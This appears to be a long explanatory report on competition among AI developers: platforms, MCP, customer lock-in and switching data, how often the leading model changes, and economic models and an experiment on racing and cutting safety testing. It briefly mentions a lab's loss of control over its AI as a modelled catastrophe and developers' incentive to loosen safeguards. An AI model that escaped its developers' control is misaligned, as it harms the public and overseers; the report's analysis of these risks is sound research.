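An AI assistant can run on many platforms, but AI developers are also trying to make it a platform itself. If outside companies write apps that work only inside ChatGPT, and people choose ChatGPT because of those apps, OpenAI gains an indirect network effect like the one Apple once had.

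OpenAI's first attempts at a platform were not encouraging. It introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, in March 2023 and withdrew them about a year later. Its GPT Store, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT, opened in January 2024, and OpenAI announced then that users had already made more than 3 million of them. That number reflects how many people tried making one, which takes only minutes. An indirect network effect depends on people using what others have made, and preferably coming back to it.

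In October 2025 OpenAI tried again with apps that run inside a conversation, from companies such as Spotify and Booking.com. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. Most of them had come before it had any such apps, so the figure indicates how many customers an app maker might reach, not whether apps attract users. OpenAI released a web browser, Atlas, the same month. With GPT-6 Astra, users can also have ChatGPT build a website or a small program and host it for them. A customer whose shop runs on OpenAI's computers has more to move when switching to a rival than one who only asks questions.

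Hardware would bring back the conditions of 1979 more fully. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. A device that people had to buy and that ran only OpenAI's assistant would be a console in the strict sense. OpenAI is unlikely to withdraw ChatGPT from phones, where its users are, so the device's success would depend on the assistant doing something there that it couldn't do on a phone.

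Anthropic has concentrated on tools for work. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, uses "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts) and connects to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic also offers Managed Agents, a service that runs customers' AI agents on Anthropic's own systems.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the main reason to doubt that any of this will produce exclusive software. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as a shared standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. If there are 5 assistants and 100 tools, and every pair needs its own connection, programmers have to write 500 connections. With a common standard, they only have to add support 105 times, once for each assistant and each tool. A travel company that uses MCP to connect its booking system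 to Claude can offer the same connection to ChatGPT.

Rivals adopted the standard quickly. OpenAI did so in March 2025 and later based its kit for ChatGPT apps on it, and Google announced its support in April. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to a new body under the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software projects. Anthropic then counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers (the programs that make a tool available) and 97 million downloads a month of the main software kits. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so there are far fewer programmers involved than downloads. Still, the makers of both leading assistants support the standard, and that alone makes tools more portable than programs for the Apple II were.

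The standard covers little beyond the connection. An app's place in ChatGPT's catalogue, its payment arrangements and its permission to see a user's data do not carry over when its maker moves to another assistant. Instructions that staff have tuned to one model may work worse with another. An AI developer could still build a lasting advantage from these, but it may lose even a long lead if users can take their work with them, as VisiCalc users could when they moved to Lotus 1-2-3.

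### Who has to race

Phone makers have the weakest reason to race, since they can rent a model and their customers can install several assistants anyway. Chip makers can sell to whoever is ahead. Nvidia even gains when leading models are easy to copy, because more companies then need chips to run them. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

Amazon can resell its competitors' models and owns part of one competitor. Fortune (2026) reported in June that its stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, based on a valuation of Anthropic that had since more than doubled. Google has mixed incentives. If Claude takes users from Gemini, the people who run Gemini have good reason to respond, but Google's cloud business still collects at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic. Google's top managers can therefore tolerate losing some users to Claude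 in a way that OpenAI's cannot.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't solve this problem by renting a rival's model, because a developer that resold one would be giving up its main business. Anthropic also owes $70.7 billion under its commitments in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half came from business customers who pay by use. Many of them can cut back or leave at short notice, so a delayed model could hurt Anthropic even if no rival gained a permanent lead. But the company has $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the year's payments, which gives it time to absorb a delay.

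Hosts that can stay out of the race still have a financial stake in it. Nvidia has raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. Oracle raised $20 billion in November and then declared its OpenAI contract fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Both companies need developers to keep buying computing power at about the present rate, whichever assistant wins.

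## How firmly users and customers are held

A race for users makes sense only if users won early tend to stay. The best evidence comes from businesses that buy access to models. They adopt new models within weeks, but when they drop an old model, they usually switch to a newer one from the same developer. Habit and stored memories may hold consumers more firmly, though there is much less evidence about consumers.

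### Other people who use the assistant

An AI assistant mostly works with one person at a time, and it drafts a letter equally well whether 10 million or 800 million other people use it. It therefore has little of the direct network effect that would hold users most firmly, as on a messaging service, where nobody can move all of their friends at once. Colleagues who share files and conversations inside one assistant do give each other a reason to stay, but a firm of 40 people can decide to move together.

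### Learning from usage data

Users may still help each other indirectly. When someone rejects an answer or rephrases a question, the developer can use a record of this to train a better model. *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that improve their products in this way.

A product can learn from customer data in two ways. Across-user learning pools many customers' data to improve the product for everyone. If a thousand people correct an assistant's Portuguese, the next person who writes in Portuguese benefits. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer whose data it uses, such as when an assistant learns that a particular lawyer wants short answers with case names first.

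Across-user learning gives a firm with more customers a better product, but customers don't always need to care how many others there are. If improvements arrive only in the next version and switching is free, a customer can pick the best assistant today and choose again next year. The number of other users matters more when a product improves while people are using it, a feature that Hagiu and Wright (2020) stressed in an earlier version of the paper. Someone who signs up for a year then has to guess which assistant will improve most during that year. If everyone expects the leader to attract the most users, and so the most data, that expectation helps the leader attract more users.

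How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an assistant's rate of avoidable mistakes, in per cent, is 10 divided by the square root of the number of conversations it has learned from, in millions. Sampling errors shrink at this rate. A leader with 100 million conversations has a rate of 1 per cent, and a rival with 25 million has a rate of 2 per cent. Once both have four times as much data, the rates are 0.5 and 1 per cent. The gap has halved from 1 percentage point to 0.5, although the leader still has four times as much data as its rival. Returns probably diminish fast for common tasks such as summarising an email and more slowly for rare ones, where even the leader has few examples.

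In *Data-enabled learning*, a policy article, Hagiu and Wright conclude that data network effects are usually weaker than standard network effects and less likely to lock customers in. Their companion article, *Is knowledge power?*, discusses seven factors that decide whether an advantage from data lasts. This work is theoretical and includes no measurements of AI assistants. But newcomers to the AI market have done too well for usage data to be giving the leaders a decisive advantage. In August 2025, for example, xAI released a coding model that won a huge share of one marketplace within a week, although its rivals had far more experience with programmers' requests.

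### Memory, settings and defaults

Within-user learning creates a switching cost, because a rival starts with no knowledge of a new customer, no matter how many other customers it has. For example, an assistant might be worth $20 a month to a new user and $26 once it knows that user well. A rival then releases a better assistant, worth $23 at first and $29 after the same amount of learning. New users choose the rival. An existing user of the first assistant would eventually gain $3 a month by switching, but would start out $3 a month worse off.

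Diminishing returns from learning about a user also lower the cost of switching. If the new assistant learns at a steady pace over a year, the user loses about $10 before it catches up with the old one, but only $3 if it learns nearly everything in the first month. A few preferences about tone and length are quick to relearn, and a user can ask the old assistant to write them down and paste the result into the new one, but years of past work and half-finished projects are harder to move.

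Being the default assistant on a phone can hold users who have no stored memories to lose. Many people use whatever assistant opens when they press a button on their phone, and never look for another. Google has long paid Apple to be the default search engine in the iPhone's browser, so both companies evidently think many people leave the setting alone. But a default may tie users to the phone maker more than to the model's developer. People who get Gemini's answers through Siri have a habit of using Siri, and Apple could replace the model behind it without asking them.

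Habit and memory have not stopped ChatGPT from losing consumer market share. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026) reports that Google took share from OpenAI after Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's. Google may have benefited from defaults, since it controls Android and the leading search engine. A smaller rival with an equally good model might have gained much less.

### Contracts and software at work

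A company that buys an assistant for its staff may sign for a fixed term, review the supplier's security and train people to use the product. A rival with a better model then earns nothing from that company until the contract ends, though at renewal the whole workforce can switch at once. Businesses that pay by use, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue, often have no such commitment. Some contracts also bind the customer to a company other than the model's developer. For example, an office that pays for Microsoft's Copilot can switch between OpenAI's models and Claude without changing supplier.

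Software developers can switch fastest. If their program already works with several models, they may only have to change the model's name in the code and test for a few hours. Switching takes more work if they have tuned their instructions to one model, because the same instructions may cause errors with another model that appear only after thousands of requests.

In early 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) sent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Google charged $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A software company that sent a billion tokens a month could have cut its bill from $3,000 to $1,250 by switching to Gemini, leaving aside the price of the model's answers. If an engineer needed two weeks to adapt and test the program, at a cost of $7,000, the savings would have covered that cost in four months. But a new leading model has lately appeared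 about every seven weeks, so by then the company might have had reason to switch again. Frequent releases make each switch less worthwhile, and some customers may stay with a developer only because they are tired of testing new models.

### What customers do when a new model comes out

The most detailed evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected data on the daily use of 249 models there from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and examined three launches using an interrupted time series. If use of an existing model drops just as a new one appears, and nothing else at the time explains the drop, the new model probably took its customers.

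*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended earlier work to December 2025 and to six model launches on OpenRouter. Use of each new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks, even when its developer had no reputation for leading models.

| New model | Use of existing models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one; other developers' models barely changed |
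| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by about as much as the new model gained, but kept many users |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No visible fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little or no visible fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No sudden fall; DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | No change in the other leading models' trends |

Google's and xAI's launches seem to have brought in new use, while Anthropic's mostly moved its own customers to a newer model. Much the same happened on Microsoft's Azure when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The share of firms using the two most popular older models fell immediately. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so these firms were almost certainly replacing one OpenAI model with another.

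These results may understate how many customers rivals lost. Daily use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. In a market growing that fast, a model can lose customers to a newcomer while its use still rises. For example, its use might grow by 5 per cent in a month when it would otherwise have grown by 20 per cent. This might be why use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 levelled off after Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared.

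### Preference or lock-in

Customers on OpenRouter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more than twice as much for input and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, had a stronger brand, or worked more smoothly with particular coding tools.

If programmers use Claude because they prefer its way of working, a rival can win them with a model they like better, but if they use it because their tools are built around it, even a better model may not be enough. Either explanation fits Anthropic's record on OpenRouter, where its models led in programming through four generations, from Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5, and customers moved to each new one soon after its release.

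Customers show some inertia even when choosing between hosts of the same model. Many companies host the same open-weight models, and OpenRouter's customers can switch hosts with very little effort. Yet Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that raised its price by 1 per cent lost only about 1.1 per cent of its use, much less than one would expect for a nearly identical product. The estimate does not measure loyalty alone, because hosts differ in speed and reliability and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some customers. It also covers only short-run changes.

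Some customers also stick with older models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes an economics workshop whose organisers found this surprising. Since OpenRouter makes it easy to swap models, they suggest that the difficulty may lie in testing a new model or rebuilding an application around it. But they say the models may also differ in ways that customers care about.

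### How many models customers use

A customer who already uses two developers' models can shift work between them immediately. Fradkin found that two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, and two chat apps, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, each sent requests to a mix of models. In the coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used most and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. This shows that the apps multi-home, but not whether individual users do, since the same mix would appear if each person used only one model.

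Azure's records show individual firms' use from July 2023 to June 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to nearly 50 per cent, but most of these firms still gave more than 90 per cent of their work to one model. The researchers conclude that firms were mainly trying out alternatives. A firm that has tested a second model can probably switch faster, so even light use of a second model weakens a developer's hold.

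Azure's records are an unreliable measure of how firms spread their work across developers. They overstate the spread by counting a firm that used two OpenAI models as multi-homing, even though OpenAI kept all of the firm's business. They also understate it by leaving out other clouds, so a firm that used an OpenAI model on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud appears to use only one model. The records don't show which error is larger.

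Customers also choose different models for different jobs. No model led in every kind of work on OpenRouter, but programming use was about as concentrated as if two or three companies of equal size shared it. In a later version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again found frequent turnover and no model dominant across uses. A developer can therefore have a firm hold on programmers but not on marketers or translators.

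### Why a router's customers are unusual

People who buy through OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. A company satisfied with one developer has less reason to pay OpenRouter's fee of about 5 per cent. Young companies that build apps are overrepresented among its customers. Programming accounts for nearly half of recent use, and role-play, in which the model acts as a character, for about 15 per cent. The data exclude use in Cursor, a popular coding tool, and in ChatGPT and other developers' own apps, so they leave out the consumers whom memory and habit would hold most strongly.

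OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most. If even they mainly moved from one Claude model to the next in 2025, a typical office is unlikely to change developers every time a rival takes the lead.

Figures on how long customers stay with a model look much worse for developers. In *The AI Colander*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) cites a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z in which models kept between a high single-digit percentage and about 40 per cent of their customers, with the best groups near the top of that range after five months. He estimates that software companies keep roughly 90 per cent over the same period. But if the study tracked individual models, it counted someone who moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as lost, even though Anthropic kept the customer. A developer's retention rate would then be higher than that of its individual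 models, possibly much higher.

### Changes in market share

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and, by Axios' account, looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025. Google then took some of its consumer market, and after Anthropic's coding tool became popular, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue from businesses by the spring of 2026. OpenAI's strong position lasted about three years, nearly as long as VisiCalc's, but it lost only part of its market and was soon catching up in coding.

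Much of Anthropic's new revenue may be money that businesses had not spent on AI before, rather than money they moved from OpenAI, so Anthropic could pass OpenAI in revenue without taking any of its customers.

Shares on OpenRouter moved faster. Demirer and colleagues put Anthropic's peak at 50 per cent of use in early 2025. Google then took the lead with just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and DeepSeek peaked at 20 per cent. xAI gained a large share from late August with Grok Code Fast 1, which it subsidised and which was free in Roo Code. The ten most-used models in December had about 60 per cent of use, and none had existed in February.

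A product's share can fall even when it loses no customers. If Claude handles 50 of 100 requests and a new model adds 50 more, Claude's share falls from 50 to 33 per cent although it handles as many requests as before. Something like this seems to have happened when Grok Code Fast 1 appeared, since use of Claude 4 Sonnet stayed on its earlier trend. Managers who watch only their share might conclude that customers are leaving and rush to respond.

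### How long a model stays at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has counted how often the leading model changes. It combines results from over 50 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that outscores every earlier one leads until a higher-scoring model comes out. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

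The count is sensitive to small differences, because any increase in the score creates a new leader, even one well within the margin of error. If only statistically significant gains counted, several leads would have lasted longer. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. In the data behind the original count, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By 1 September, Epoch AI had revised the scores to 161.7 and 162.5, which put Fable 5 in front.

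The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two interpretations of the result. GPT-4 was exceptional when it came out, so its long lead partly reflects how far behind its rivals started. Competition has also become much fiercer since then, with smaller and more frequent gains.

Many of the new top-scoring models replaced a model from the same company. In the September data, the top-scoring model changed 17 times between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and in 8 of those changes one OpenAI model replaced another. From 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI had the top-scoring model on 668 of 831 days, or 80 per cent. Three of its leads lasted between 180 and 216 days. Google's two leads in the same period lasted 16 and 23 days.

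Leading the index has been a poor guide to which developer gains customers. OpenAI had the top score from 11 December 2025 until June 2026, and during those months Anthropic passed it in business revenue. One reason is that most customers don't buy the most capable model. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, at least 90 per cent of use on OpenRouter went to models well below the highest score available, since cheaper ones were good enough for the work. Another is that programmers judge models by their own experience. The software developer Simon Willison recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was widely regarded as the best model at the start of November 2025. Three other models overtook it that month. Claude Opus 4.5 then took the lead and, in most practitioners' view, kept it for a couple of months, though neither Claude model ever topped the index.

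## Why a rival might release sooner and test less

A developer that is losing customers to a competitor's new model has to decide how long to test its own before release. Another week of testing may prevent some harm, but it also means another week of selling an older product than the competitor's. How much revenue the developer loses by waiting depends largely on whether the customers who leave come back.

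### One more week of testing

A developer that cares only about profit gains from another week of testing if

*q* × *f* × *H* > *d* + *n* × *v*

The left side is the developer's share of the expected harm that the week prevents. *H* is the harm a serious failure would do to everyone, *f* is the fraction that falls on the developer (through lawsuits or lost business, for example), and *q* is how much the week lowers the chance of such a failure. The right side is the profit lost by waiting. *d* is what the new model would have earned from existing customers that week, *n* is the number of customers who choose a rival because of the delay, and *v* is the profit each of them would have brought in before coming back.

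The following example uses invented numbers. A serious failure would cause $50 billion of harm, and the developer would bear a fifth of it, or $10 billion. Each week of testing is half as effective as the week before.

| Week of testing | Fall in the chance of a serious failure (percentage points) | Expected harm avoided, developer's share | Expected harm avoided, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | $40 million | $200 million |
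| 2 | 0.2 | $20 million | $100 million |
| 3 | 0.1 | $10 million | $50 million |
| 4 | 0.05 | $5 million | $25 million |
| 5 | 0.025 | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |

Each week of delay costs the developer $2 million in profit from existing customers. It also sends 100,000 customers, worth $10 a month each, to a rival. With weak lock-in, they come back after a month, so the developer loses $1 million on them and $3 million in all. It tests for four weeks, because a fifth week would save it only $2.5 million. With strong lock-in, they stay away for three years. The developer then loses $36 million on them and $38 million in all, so it stops testing after one week.

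Skipping the other three weeks leaves the chance of a serious failure 0.35 percentage points higher, which adds $175 million to the expected harm, most of it to other people. The $36 million is mainly a transfer, because the rival earns roughly what the developer loses. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would test for three weeks even with strong lock-in.

A rival's hit product raises *n*. If no competitor has a comparable model, or if every competitor delays for the same week, few customers leave, and it hardly matters how long they would stay away. Managers can estimate *n* and *v* from past launches, but *q* is a guess about a kind of failure that may never have happened, and a company in a hurry may find it easy to guess low.

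### When leads are short

The leading model now changes about every seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 led for about 50, which is evidence against strong lock-in. Shorter leads have two opposite effects on the incentive to release early. Suppose a leading model earns an extra $10 million for each week it leads. A 50-week lead is worth $500 million and a seven-week lead only $70 million, so developers have much less to gain from racing. But a week's delay uses up 14 per cent of the shorter lead, compared with 2 per cent of the longer one.

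A week of testing costs the developer $10 million in both cases, and that is the amount it has to weigh against the harm. Faster turnover alone therefore gives it no new reason to cut a week of testing. The weekly cost may even fall, because a model that a rival is about to overtake is probably only slightly better than the alternatives.

Short leads make a long review harder to pay for. Suppose preparing the model costs $50 million, each week of the lead brings in $10 million, and an outside evaluation takes four weeks. With a 50-week lead, the developer still earns $460 million after the evaluation. With a seven-week lead, it earns $30 million and loses $20 million overall, whereas without the evaluation it would have made a $20 million profit. A developer that expects this will plan a shorter review, start the evaluation earlier or not build the model at all. If it has already spent the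 $50 million, that cost should no longer affect its decision, though investors who want their money back may disagree.

### Shipping early and securing later

Software companies faced a similar choice long before AI assistants. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson attributed much of the insecurity of commercial software to its makers' incentives. Network effects and switching costs tend to leave a market with one dominant firm, especially when the first copy of a program costs millions to produce and later copies cost almost nothing. An early start is therefore very valuable, and Anderson argues that it is perfectly rational under these conditions to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

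He also cites a result from the economics of lock-in, which holds that a company's customer base should be worth the total cost to those customers of switching. If a million customers would each have to spend $200 to change suppliers, the base is worth $200 million, and a company should be willing to spend up to that much to win it. That spending can include the losses the company risks by skipping security work.

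Anderson argues that a platform owner has to attract the programmers who might write the next killer application, and that strict security makes their work harder. He explains the weak protection in Windows 95 and 98 this way. An AI developer that wants other companies to build on its model has a similar reason to loosen safeguards, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests will also block some legitimate ones.

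His evidence on who pays for failures supports the role of *f* in the calculation above. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Outside review doesn't necessarily correct bad incentives. Software makers who paid for their own security evaluations had reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions.

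Extra testing may also achieve less than expected. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent, and so has almost certainly missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10 per cent, but his assumptions imply the lower figures.) If an AI model has that many independent weaknesses, another week of testing would do little to stop attackers, and the developer would do better to work on safeguards that block whole classes of attack.

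Only part of Anderson's argument applies to AI assistants. They have little of the network effect he starts from, and customers can try a second assistant cheaply. But a developer that runs a model in its own data centre can add a filter within hours of discovering a problem, so "version 3" comes sooner and early release is more tempting. It can't do that for a model whose weights it has published, and a later version can't undo the harm if somebody has already used the model to make a weapon.

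### A race that rewards skimping

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

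In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In a commercial race, lock-in would have much the same effect as enmity, because a company loses more from a rival's success when customers won't come back.

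The model's outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability over the second team. If the top two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 0.9, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still match the score of a rival that takes no precautions. If the rival's capability rises to 1.3, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 per cent. A rival's progress can therefore make the leading company less careful, even if the leader already has the hit product.

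The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding more teams increases the danger here, as it usually does in the model. More surprisingly, teams in the model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to take risks. Real AI developers, by contrast, can see competitors' test scores on the day of each launch.

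The model's percentages have no empirical basis. It describes one race with one winner, in which a team can gain ground only by giving up safety. That fits a race to a single decisive system better than a contest for subscribers, where developers of AI assistants compete again every few weeks and the company in second place still has paying customers.

### Three labs and a shared risk

Armstrong and his colleagues leave out time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development. Its model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Each uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any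 lab, such as a loss of control over its AI, destroys what all three have at stake. If there is none, they compete for a commercial prize, and labs that reach that final level earlier are more likely to win it.

On Gan's figures, arriving a month sooner raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 per cent, with 0.25 points from getting the money earlier and 2.5 points from better odds of winning the prize. The lab weighs that gain against the added risk, but it counts only its own loss, a third of the three labs' combined loss. So it will wait another month only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

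If a rule sets one research share for all three labs, that calculation includes all three labs' losses, and the prize gives no reason to hurry because one of the labs will win it anyway. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25 per cent.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
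| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, a head start counting half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Research falls more than 800-fold under the common rule, but the period grows less than fourfold because computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the labs do. In the model, delay makes the labs safer because safety research continues in the meantime.

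The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of two causes one removes first, the contest or each lab's failure to count all the harm from its own research. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each lab first has to count all the harm, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for 39 per cent of the improvement. The contest's average share is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other; a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight to every reason for speed. In another version of Gan's model, where full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share is 44 per cent.

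If the industry's total risk at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, adding labs makes each one move faster, as the table shows. If each new lab instead adds its own risk, each may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

Publishing research has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's work would speed up all of them equally, and none could get ahead. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings to themselves. On Gan's figures, a five-month head start would still multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.45. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

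A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three labs. If it cuts its research to the level the rule would require, its two rivals go from 50 per cent to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve.

Better safety research also loses part of its benefit because labs respond to it by speeding up. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old pace, but only to 66 per cent once the labs sped up. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own pace.

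### What Gan's model takes for granted

Gan doesn't measure how strongly the market rewards a head start, but assumes that racing labs put half their computing into research, then sets the strength of the contest so that labs in the model choose to do so. The contest therefore accounts for any speed that the other two causes don't explain. Even if labs hurry because their governments want to beat China, or because their managers think the danger is small, their hurry counts as an effect of the commercial prize in the model. The 18 months and the 75 per cent also come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data.

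The method stops working if the risk from full-speed development is below about 12 per cent. Below that level, the labs would put more than half their computing into research even if there were no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates don't assume full-speed development. If managers hold similar views, they would race under this model even if no product had locked in any customers.

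The prize also represents a hit product poorly. Customers use 45 per cent of the computing in the racing case, but serving them adds nothing to the labs' payoff. A lab in the model can't lose subscribers during a delay or gain them by being safer. The closest equivalent to lock-in is the modest value of a head start. Being a month ahead of two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35.0 per cent. But small changes in this reward have a large effect. If a head start counted half as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. Evidence on how likely users are to stay with a product would therefore test the model better than further calculation.

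The labs in Gan's model also never decide how long to test a finished AI system. The model therefore gives a reason for faster development, but not for less safety review.

### A race game with human players

Models like these assume that companies work out their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead observed people playing the role of companies in a technology race. The study recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in its main regressions. Each participant raced against one other.

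In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more at once, whatever the other player did:

| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival is Safe | Payoff if the rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player who was further ahead won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got half each. But winners risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

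When the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe in a nine-round game earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 6.8. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99. Each player therefore has an incentive to be slightly less safe than the other.

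Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. People's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

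The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns nobody had predicted and so is more likely to pick up chance ones. The clearest finding was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were higher in the round after the rival chose it, by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 in the fullest regressions. In the type of regression the researchers had registered, the estimate was about half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

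The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title depends on it. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. This result was significant when the regression controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind chose it again less often, if anything.

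Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. It offers some evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. This may not hold for AI companies, where many people take part in a release decision and a failure can hurt people outside the company. The players also saw each choice their rival made, whereas a developer sees when a competitor releases a model but often not how thoroughly it was tested. The developer may wrongly assume that a fast release had little testing and cut its own testing in response.

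In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in groups of up to five. Larger groups did not consistently choose Unsafe more often, although Gan's result on the number of labs might suggest they would. But a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race, so the models' choices are poor evidence of what managers would do.

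### Rushed work in structural biology

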